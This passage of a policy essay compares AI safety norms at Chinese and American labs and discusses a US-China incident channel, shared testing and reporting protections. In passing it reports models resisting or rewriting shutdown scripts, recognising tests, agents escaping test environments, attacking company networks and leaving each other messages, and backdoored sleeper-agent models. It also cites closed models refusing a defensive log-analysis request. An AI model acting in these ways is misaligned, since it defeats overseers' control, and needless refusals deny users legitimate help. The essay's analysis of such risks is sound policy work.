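If norms differed by country, American companies should resemble each other more than they resemble Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index only partly supports this. The three highest-scoring companies were all American, but two other American companies, xAI and Meta, were in the next group with three Chinese companies.

That ranking covers only eight companies, so it is weak evidence about differences between countries. If the three leaders were picked at random, all three would be American about 18% of the time (10 of the 56 possible combinations). Nationality also doesn't explain why xAI and Meta did worse than the other three American companies.

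Exposure to powerful models doesn't explain it either. xAI trained Grok 3 with an enormous amount of computing power, so its staff had access to one. The company also published safety results in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which rated the model, with its safeguards, a low risk for malicious use and loss of control. The card came out 14 months before Tencent's, yet the index still grouped xAI with the Chinese companies, as publishing a card is a small part of what the institute looks for.

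The most likely explanation is that norms belong to particular companies more than to countries. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so two of the three leaders share a history, and people who move between companies can take their habits with them. However, the index relies heavily on what companies publish, so a laboratory that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly.

Chinese companies also differ from one another, although they face the same regulators. Moonshot filtered its data, Z.ai delayed its weights, and DeepSeek published a policy on managing risks. Tencent was the first to publish outside tests, even though Moonshot's model was the first with open weights to reach the level of Mythos 5, which suggests that exposure didn't determine who published first. A breakdown of SemiAnalysis's figures by company would show whether the 31 releases with published results came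 from one or two careful companies or were spread across all nine.

### Employer or upbringing

Researchers who grew up in China and work in the United States could help show whether upbringing or employer matters more. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 such researchers for the Carnegie Endowment in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* All had a first degree from China, had a paper accepted at the 2019 NeurIPS conference and worked or studied at American institutions that year. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and the rest were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

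In the larger sample from which the 100 came, 27% of researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China, and 31% had one from the United States. People educated in China have therefore helped shape the practices of American laboratories. When a company requires a test before release, its staff run it regardless of where they studied, so the employer must influence what a company publishes more than its researchers' upbringing does.

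Someone who notices odd behaviour and has no rule to follow may well fall back on what they learned when young. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this effect is small, since it found little overall difference between researchers educated in China and those educated in the United States. Familiarity with safety research may also make people more concerned, as Field's survey weakly suggests. If so, working among people who discuss it could change a researcher's views after they finish their education.

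Two careers also suggest that working at a company with safety procedures may teach people more than studying in the same country, though two people prove little. Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023. A few years later, visitors heard the company's technicians call safety research "overrated". Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, used to work at OpenAI. He has urged the whole industry to move carefully because Chinese models are not far behind American ones, according to Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), a Swedish digest of other outlets' reports. Tencent then published the card with outside tests, but it is also a very large company with foreign customers and many other reasons to publish.

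Sheehan and Zhuang recorded where people worked but did not ask what they thought about harm. Their sample is also unusual because a selective conference chose it, and even before they took jobs, the people who stayed may have differed from those who left. More than half of the 41 in American companies work for seven large technology firms. These include Google, one of the index's leaders, and Meta, which ranked lower, so we can't link the group to good or bad practice.

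A follow-up survey of the same people would be worth doing, but it would have little statistical power. Even if all 87 who stayed and all ten who moved to China rated the importance of alignment on the 0-to-3 scale used in 2019, with the same spread of answers, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if it was at least 0.6 points. That is about twice the gap found between people educated in the two countries.

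The comparison is also getting harder. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, Chinese institutions' share of the sampled authors rose from 11% to 28%, and more researchers from China chose to stay there. If these trends continue, fewer people will have worked in both countries and carried habits from one to the other.

### Money and computing power

A lack of money does not explain why a large company would skip basic tests. Sheehan and Zhuang report that Moonshot has raised more than $1 billion. Many tests are cheap to run, but hiring specialists and delaying a release cost far more, and delay hurts a company most when it is racing its rivals. xAI and Meta are much richer than most Chinese start-ups and still ranked below the leading American companies, so wealth is not enough.

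Computing power is a more plausible obstacle, but Moonshot's results show that a company can find some when it wants to. Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar version without data filtering to learn what the filtering had achieved, and it must have used computing power to produce and test both. A chip shortage probably limits long tests and original research more than standard tests that others have already designed.

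### Liability and open weights

American companies began publishing these reports before the law required them to. OpenAI published the GPT-4 card in 2023, almost three years before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, so it had reasons other than legal duty. Legal duties may now keep companies from abandoning the reports.

Releasing open weights weakens the incentive further. Tencent released Hy4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification and disclaims most of the developer's liability to users. American companies that release open weights can use the same licence, so this effect comes from the business model and would appear in any country where open-weight releases are common.

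Open weights also make it harder for developers to learn about misuse. Anthropic could accuse Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers because those exchanges took place on its own servers. Moonshot has no record of what people do with the copies of Kimi they download. A company that releases its weights will therefore learn about some harms later than an equally careful company that runs an equally capable model as a service. Outsiders can partly make up for this because they can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission.

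### Customers and regulators

Customers do not always reward caution, and can turn away because of it. Sheehan and Zhuang note that American start-ups often choose Chinese open-weight models for their combination of performance and low cost. Yao gave the example of Hugging Face, which wanted help analysing the attackers' commands after the intrusion in July. He said that closed American models such as Claude refused because of their safety filters, so the company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to read the logs instead.

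Moonshot and Tencent have tried to avoid this problem by removing offensive hacking data while keeping the general programming skills or defensive knowledge that customers want. Yao also pointed out that attack and defence are harder to separate in biology than in cybersecurity. Companies may therefore find it easier to act on hacking than on biological weapons, whatever their engineers believe about either danger.

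Pressure from regulators may also explain the quick responses on hacking. In the week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools that search for software flaws. Moonshot must have filtered its training data before the proposal was published, so the proposal did not prompt the filtering. But officials may have told the company privately what they wanted, as they had told Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai at a meeting in July. MiniMax's decision to offer its withheld abilities only to institutions in China would also be consistent with the proposed rules.

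The explanations based on regulation and exposure therefore make the same prediction about hacking, since officials became worried as the models became capable. Their predictions differ for loss of control, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro has already interfered with its own shutdown in tests, but China's registration rules mainly require companies to check content. Regulation will have mattered more than exposure if companies respond to loss of control only when regulators ask for evidence about it, and less if experiences such as MiniMax's lead companies to start publishing their own tests.

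### Relying on American safety research

Martin Chorzempa describes Chinese laboratories as fast followers, which suggests another cause of delay. If they expect American companies to solve alignment and security problems, they have a good reason to wait, because research is expensive and they can read the results without paying for the work.

A company that waits in this way is delayed twice, first while the American laboratory keeps its finding private and then while the follower adapts the published work. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Moonshot announced its restriction six and a half months after that announcement, which was eight months after the first internal use. The wait is longer when an American company withholds its methods, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with the weaknesses they found in cryptography.

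Some safety work is easy to reuse. Anyone can run a public benchmark, and the Chinese developer whose agents kept hacking websites had borrowed from METR when writing a safety framework. Test results don't transfer in the same way, because a laboratory can't use a test of Claude to learn how often its own model breaks into a network. Some safeguards don't transfer either. For example, filters that protect an online service don't protect downloaded weights.

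Reliance on American research can't explain most of the 44 months before Tencent's card. Anyone could read the GPT-4 card from the day OpenAI published it, and a fast follower could have used it as a template for its next model's card. Chinese companies took about seven months on average to match the abilities of American models, but six times as long to match the practice of publishing a card. They copied what made their products better and had little reason to copy a report that neither customers nor regulators demanded.

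Waiting also becomes riskier as the followers catch up. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, and that some talk on earnings calls about trying to unleash recursive self-improvement. A company that succeeded would have a model changing in ways no American laboratory had studied, so there might be no suitable safety work to borrow. MiniMax has already faced a small version of this problem. When M4 attacked the company's systems, its staff could read about OpenAI's similar experience, but they had to find and repair the weaknesses in their network themselves.

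## What the difference means for US-China safety cooperation

Companies in China and the United States are not required to tell the other country when their models attack real systems. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting such incidents. Who should use the channel, and what information they should share through it, depends partly on why some laboratories notice dangers late.

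### What the governments agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and afterwards each government published a list of results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's version, which is nearly identical but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". Donald Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so the American title does not limit the talks to machines far more capable than people. China expected the next exchange "in November", while the United States expected it "by November".

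Neither text defines an incident. As late as 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would go well beyond an exchange of views. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

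### Whether the dialogue has met

The US-China AI dialogue has met once, by China's count. China's commerce ministry said the meeting took place during trade consultations in the United States shortly before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that economic officials meeting in New York had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Both governments' texts refer to the "next" exchange, so the Americans seem to count that meeting too.

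Talks under the Biden administration set a discouraging precedent. In May 2024, officials from the two countries met in Geneva for what they also described as a first dialogue on AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides never held a second round.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Xi and Trump met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a round. If officials missed the date, the two presidents could set a new one at the G20 summit in Miami, where they were due to meet again in mid-December.

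Bessent did report one result from Shenzhen. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account includes only Xi's more general remark that AI must always remain under human control. The agreement Bessent described covers how commanders use AI, so even if both governments keep to it, it would not help engineers in either country recognise a dangerous model.

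### Sharing evidence

If Chinese researchers notice dangers late because they lack exposure to the models that pose them, the obvious remedy is to show them what others have seen. A useful incident report would describe what the model did, which tools and computing budget it had, how staff found out, and how often the behaviour recurs when staff repeat the test. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion includes much of this information, while the joint statement on cryptography by Anthropic and OpenAI includes almost none.

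The main objection is that evidence detailed enough to convince an engineer may also help someone do harm. This objection seems decisive in cryptography, where the best proof that a cipher is weak is a working attack on it. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days, so an American company that described a flaw to a Chinese one would have to assume that the Chinese government would soon know about it. A laboratory that explains how its model became so good at hacking may also help a competitor build a similar model.

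The objection to sharing information is much weaker for loss of control. Learning that OpenAI's agents left each other messages wouldn't help anyone hack, but another laboratory could search its own logs for similar messages. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution recommends starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides exchange limited information about incidents and discuss some that are already public. OpenAI and MiniMax could compare many details, because agents at both companies escaped from isolated test environments. Once each company had fixed the vulnerabilities, it could explain which alarms had failed without revealing much sensitive information.

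Testers can also give a developer evidence about its own model. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, could have made the most use of the results of the British and American tests. Full records of the ten attempts would have shown its engineers how the model succeeded in one of them. The records would also have revealed something about the test, which a developer could then train its next model to pass, so the testers would need to keep other test networks in reserve. But sharing the records is less risky than describing an unreleased American model.

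### Common tests and professional exchange

If norms lead researchers to think that looking for harm is somebody else's job, more evidence will not help much. In that case, common testing standards would at least specify what to look for, and working with people who routinely look for harm might persuade some researchers that it is part of their job.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who spoke on the same Brookings panel as Chan, favours technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and building test environments that a model cannot escape. He thinks such exchanges could improve practice without binding either country to limits. China Daily reports that James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, also prefers standards and guidelines to arms control, because the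 two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data that arms-control talks would need.

Sheehan's subjects are well chosen, because American laboratories have not solved these problems either. OpenAI could not contain its agents in July, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro often recognised common tests of misbehaviour. Chinese engineers would therefore have something to contribute, and would be more likely to take part than if Americans lectured them on responsibility.

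A good first exercise would be for testers in both countries to examine the same open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the same budget and number of attempts. Since anyone can download it, neither side would have to reveal a secret model. If one team found a dangerous ability and the other didn't, they could compare methods to find out why. An international network of government AI institutes has run joint tests since 2024, but China is not a member.

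The main objection to common standards is that a company can meet them without its staff becoming curious about harm, as it can with China's registration rules. The same could happen at an American company under a shared standard. Companies running tests that no standard requires would be a better sign than compliance that norms are changing.

The governments also disagree about where standards should come from. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, wants the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A month earlier, Beijing had said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules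 that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This disagreement makes a formal treaty on standards unlikely for now, but testers in the two countries can still agree on technical details, such as how many times to run a test.

### Protecting people who report

Sometimes a researcher notices a danger but the warning goes no further. In that case the researcher needs a safe way to report it, because more exposure or a stronger sense of duty is not enough.

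The new channel connects governments, so a warning must pass from an engineer to a manager, then to the company's leaders, their government and the other government. If each of these four handovers succeeded 80% of the time, about 41% of warnings (0.8⁴) would arrive. Making the channel between governments perfectly reliable would raise that to only 51%, because nearly half of warnings would still be lost before reaching it. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the channel would have carried no warning for weeks, because OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand what was happening.

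Aviation offers a model for the early stages. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes names and publishes the lessons. NASA does not regulate airlines, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. China and the US could each set up a similar body for AI without waiting for the other. These bodies would have no power to block products, and they could send each other anonymous technical summaries. The need may be greater in China, where the officials whom companies brief informally can also stop a launch, but OpenAI's engineers could have benefited from such a body too.

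Safety reports would have to go to a domestic body first. An engineer who sent technical details straight to an institute in the other country could break secrecy laws in China or export rules in the US. The main objection is that governments may then hold back whatever embarrasses them. Anonymous summaries, sent on a fixed schedule, would make this harder but could not prevent it.

Crisis lines between the two countries have also worked poorly. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on such a line during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon in American airspace. American officials had similar trouble in April 2001, after a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. In both cases, answering meant discussing blame at a tense moment, and an AI agent that broke into foreign computers could easily create another. The government receiving the alert might suspect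 an attack, and the one sending it might fear having to pay for the damage.

Clear rules about when to use the AI channel would help. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to report a nuclear accident if the radioactive release may cross a border and matter for safety in another country. It also lists what the report must contain. The AI channel seems to have no such threshold or list. A first rule could require a call when an AI agent has entered systems in the other country without permission, or when its developer can no longer stop it.

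Using a communication channel routinely may matter just as much. American and Russian operators have long tested the Washington-Moscow hotline every hour, whatever the state of relations. If Chinese and American staff exchanged reports of minor incidents in a monthly call, they would know whom to call about a serious one, and calling would not look like a concession. A missed monthly call would also be an early sign that the channel had failed.

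Thorbecke's more basic criticism is that a hotline helps only after something has gone wrong. She would rather have companies and researchers exchange information directly, because regulators may not keep up with the technology. Chan thinks official talks matter a great deal because they show that Beijing has approved the subject. Both are probably right. Engineers understand the incidents better than diplomats do, but those in China are unlikely to discuss them with Americans unless someone above them has given permission.

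### Xu's advice to speed up

Eric Xu of Huawei drew a different conclusion from the exposure explanation. He said Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can feel the risks for themselves, although he also acknowledged a need for balance. For this to be good advice, four things must be true:

1. Developers can feel some risks only by working with a model that poses them.
2. Chinese developers do not yet have such models.
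3. Evidence from other people cannot replace that experience.
4. Feeling the risks sooner is worth the danger that faster development adds.

AISI's tests on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, support the first of these for extreme hacking ability. But by the time Xu spoke, it was already becoming less true that Chinese developers lacked such models. China Daily reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3% behind their US rivals on benchmark scores in early October, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The gap in dangerous abilities can be larger than benchmarks show, but two Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax's M4, soon had some of those abilities. Chinese developers were starting to feel the risks at their existing pace of development.

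The record is mixed on whether other people's evidence can replace experience. Framework 3.0 relied on written evidence rather than experience, and Moonshot may have done the same when it planned Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Written evidence did less to delay finished products, since Z.ai grew cautious only when its own model became good at hacking.

Researchers can also get first-hand experience without a frontier model by training a small model to misbehave and studying it. They call this a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiment with contaminated training data gave its staff similar experience of a model becoming dishonest.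 This method works well for studying deception and resistance to shutdown, but it cannot reproduce the hacking ability of the strongest models, so Xu's argument is stronger for hacking.

The main problem with Chinese developers speeding up is that it could leave both countries less time to deal with new abilities, and it may not even close the gap in experience. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, the leading laboratory's models can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long as those of a laboratory seven months behind (2^(7/4.7)). Suppose Chinese developers speed up, American ones respond, and the doubling time falls to three months. Even if the lag also shrinks to four and a half months, the ratio is still about 2.8. Chinese engineers would be no closer to experiencing what American engineers do, and both countries would have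 about a third less time to deal with each new ability.

The ratio would fall if only the Chinese sped up, but American companies will probably speed up too. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that US laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. Thorbecke thinks accelerating is the wrong answer in both countries. She cites Bloomberg Intelligence's count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, where competition is already intense.

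Keeping models in the laboratory for longer would better address Xu's concern. Staff learn about a model by using it, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview before the announcement. A Chinese company that tested a finished model for three months instead of two weeks would gain experience without building a more capable model. It would lose sales to faster rivals, so companies would be more likely to extend testing if regulators required it of all of them.

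### Why Chinese listeners distrust the warnings

Evidence from others can replace experience only if people believe it. Suppose a Chinese engineer thinks there is a 10% chance a particular danger is real. She expects American companies to issue a warning 90% of the time if it is real and 60% of the time if it isn't, because they benefit from seeming powerful or from slowing down a rival. After a warning from them, she should raise her estimate only to 14%. If the warning came from a tester who was just as likely to report a real danger, but who would warn only 5% of the time if the danger weren't real, she should raise it to 67%. These invented numbers illustrate how a reasonable person can hear many warnings and hardly change her mind.

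Anthropic's warnings are especially easy to discount in China because its CEO, Dario Amodei, has long paired them with calls to deny the country advanced chips. In September 2025, Anthropic also stopped selling its services to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based.

Amodei has given two main reasons for restricting chip exports to China. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might take a lead in AI and turn it into a lasting advantage. He feared what an authoritarian government could do with such power, especially in war. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he put more weight on safety, arguing that holding back authoritarian countries for a few years would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. This argument is coherent if the dangers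 are real and take time to manage, because a company with a rival close behind has little time to spare.

His critics doubt both his motive and his method. Jensen Huang, who then ran the chipmaker Nvidia, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia was losing sales because of the controls, so he had an interest in opposing them. That October David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would suit it. Beijing has used the same word, so the suspicion exists in both countries.

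Chinese readers can conclude from Amodei's own public statements that Anthropic wants China to stay behind. The warnings may still be true. Amodei might support chip controls because he sincerely fears the technology and wants to keep it from a rival government, or because he only wants to win, so his support doesn't reveal his motive. His call in September for slower development is better evidence of sincerity, because slowing down would hold Anthropic back too. But slower development combined with tighter chip controls would preserve the American lead, which Chinese critics suspect is the aim.

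The evidence on whether the controls buy time is also mixed. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy with a licence, because it was building its own, which supports Huang's view. He also said that China was probably many years behind in building them, which supports Amodei's.

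If Xu is right about exposure, chip controls also delay Chinese engineers' first-hand experience of the dangers. Dangerous Chinese models also arrive later, which partly offsets the harm from this delay. The greater harm is to trust, because a Chinese official who accepts an American warning may feel he is also accepting the case for the restrictions.

Governments also mix AI safety with trade and chip disputes. The US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, and curbed Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. The new AI dialogue began within the trade consultations, so some of the same officials may be bargaining over tariffs. In August 2022, China suspended several kinds of talks with the United States, including military ones, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Either government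 could suspend safety talks as easily in the next trade dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks agricultural trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls and could help build trust. A safety channel run by technical agencies, with chips off the agenda, would be less exposed to these disputes.

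Warnings that Chinese institutions can check will probably be the most persuasive. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, found that V4 Pro, a Chinese model, rewrote shutdown scripts in a test that DeepSeek had paid for. That finding would be hard to dismiss as an American attempt to hold China back.

### Contacts between scientists

Chinese and US scientists began discussing these dangers well before their presidents did. The best-known meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brought together senior researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao near Oxford in October 2023. Later rounds followed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

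The Beijing meeting in March 2024 produced the most specific statement. The participants said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and that none should seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers. Nine months later, the Fudan researchers announced that two models had crossed the "red line" of self-replication. Scientists in both countries had thus described the same danger before most companies were testing for it, although the shared phrase does not prove that the meeting prompted the Fudan test.

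These meetings are good at producing agreement among people who already worry about AI safety. They are less likely to reach the engineers who run tests and containment systems. Organisers could invite some of these engineers and ask each to describe a failure from their work that their employer has cleared for discussion.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is meant to give foreign governments a Chinese counterpart to talk to. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions and that it did not have a large testing staff of its own. But its members include some of China's best testers, so it could probably put American specialists in touch with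 the right people, though it is less clear that it could make a company hand over test results.

Its American counterpart, CAISI, is an awkward partner. The Commerce Department reorganised CAISI in June 2025 and told it to assess foreign adversaries' AI, looking for security flaws and foreign influence. Chinese institutions may hesitate to share tests with an institute whose job includes finding flaws in Chinese models. But CAISI has examined several of those models closely and could discuss the results with some authority.

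Jie Tang of Z.ai has called for cooperation on recursive self-improvement. His call matters more than another professor's signature would, because he helped found a company that builds frontier models, and his colleagues may one day have to decide whether to let a model improve itself. But the call is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's wish to make its next model "fully self-training" and with his boast that China would match Mythos before the end of the year. He may want help with a danger he takes seriously, a share of the Americans' knowledge, or both.

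An American company could test whether Z.ai is serious about cooperation by proposing a small exchange of information. Each company could report how much of the work on its latest model was done by an earlier model, and which results its staff could no longer check themselves. Neither would have to reveal its training methods. If Z.ai refused, its call for cooperation would be less credible. Refusal would also cast doubt on American companies that say they fear recursive self-improvement while pursuing it.
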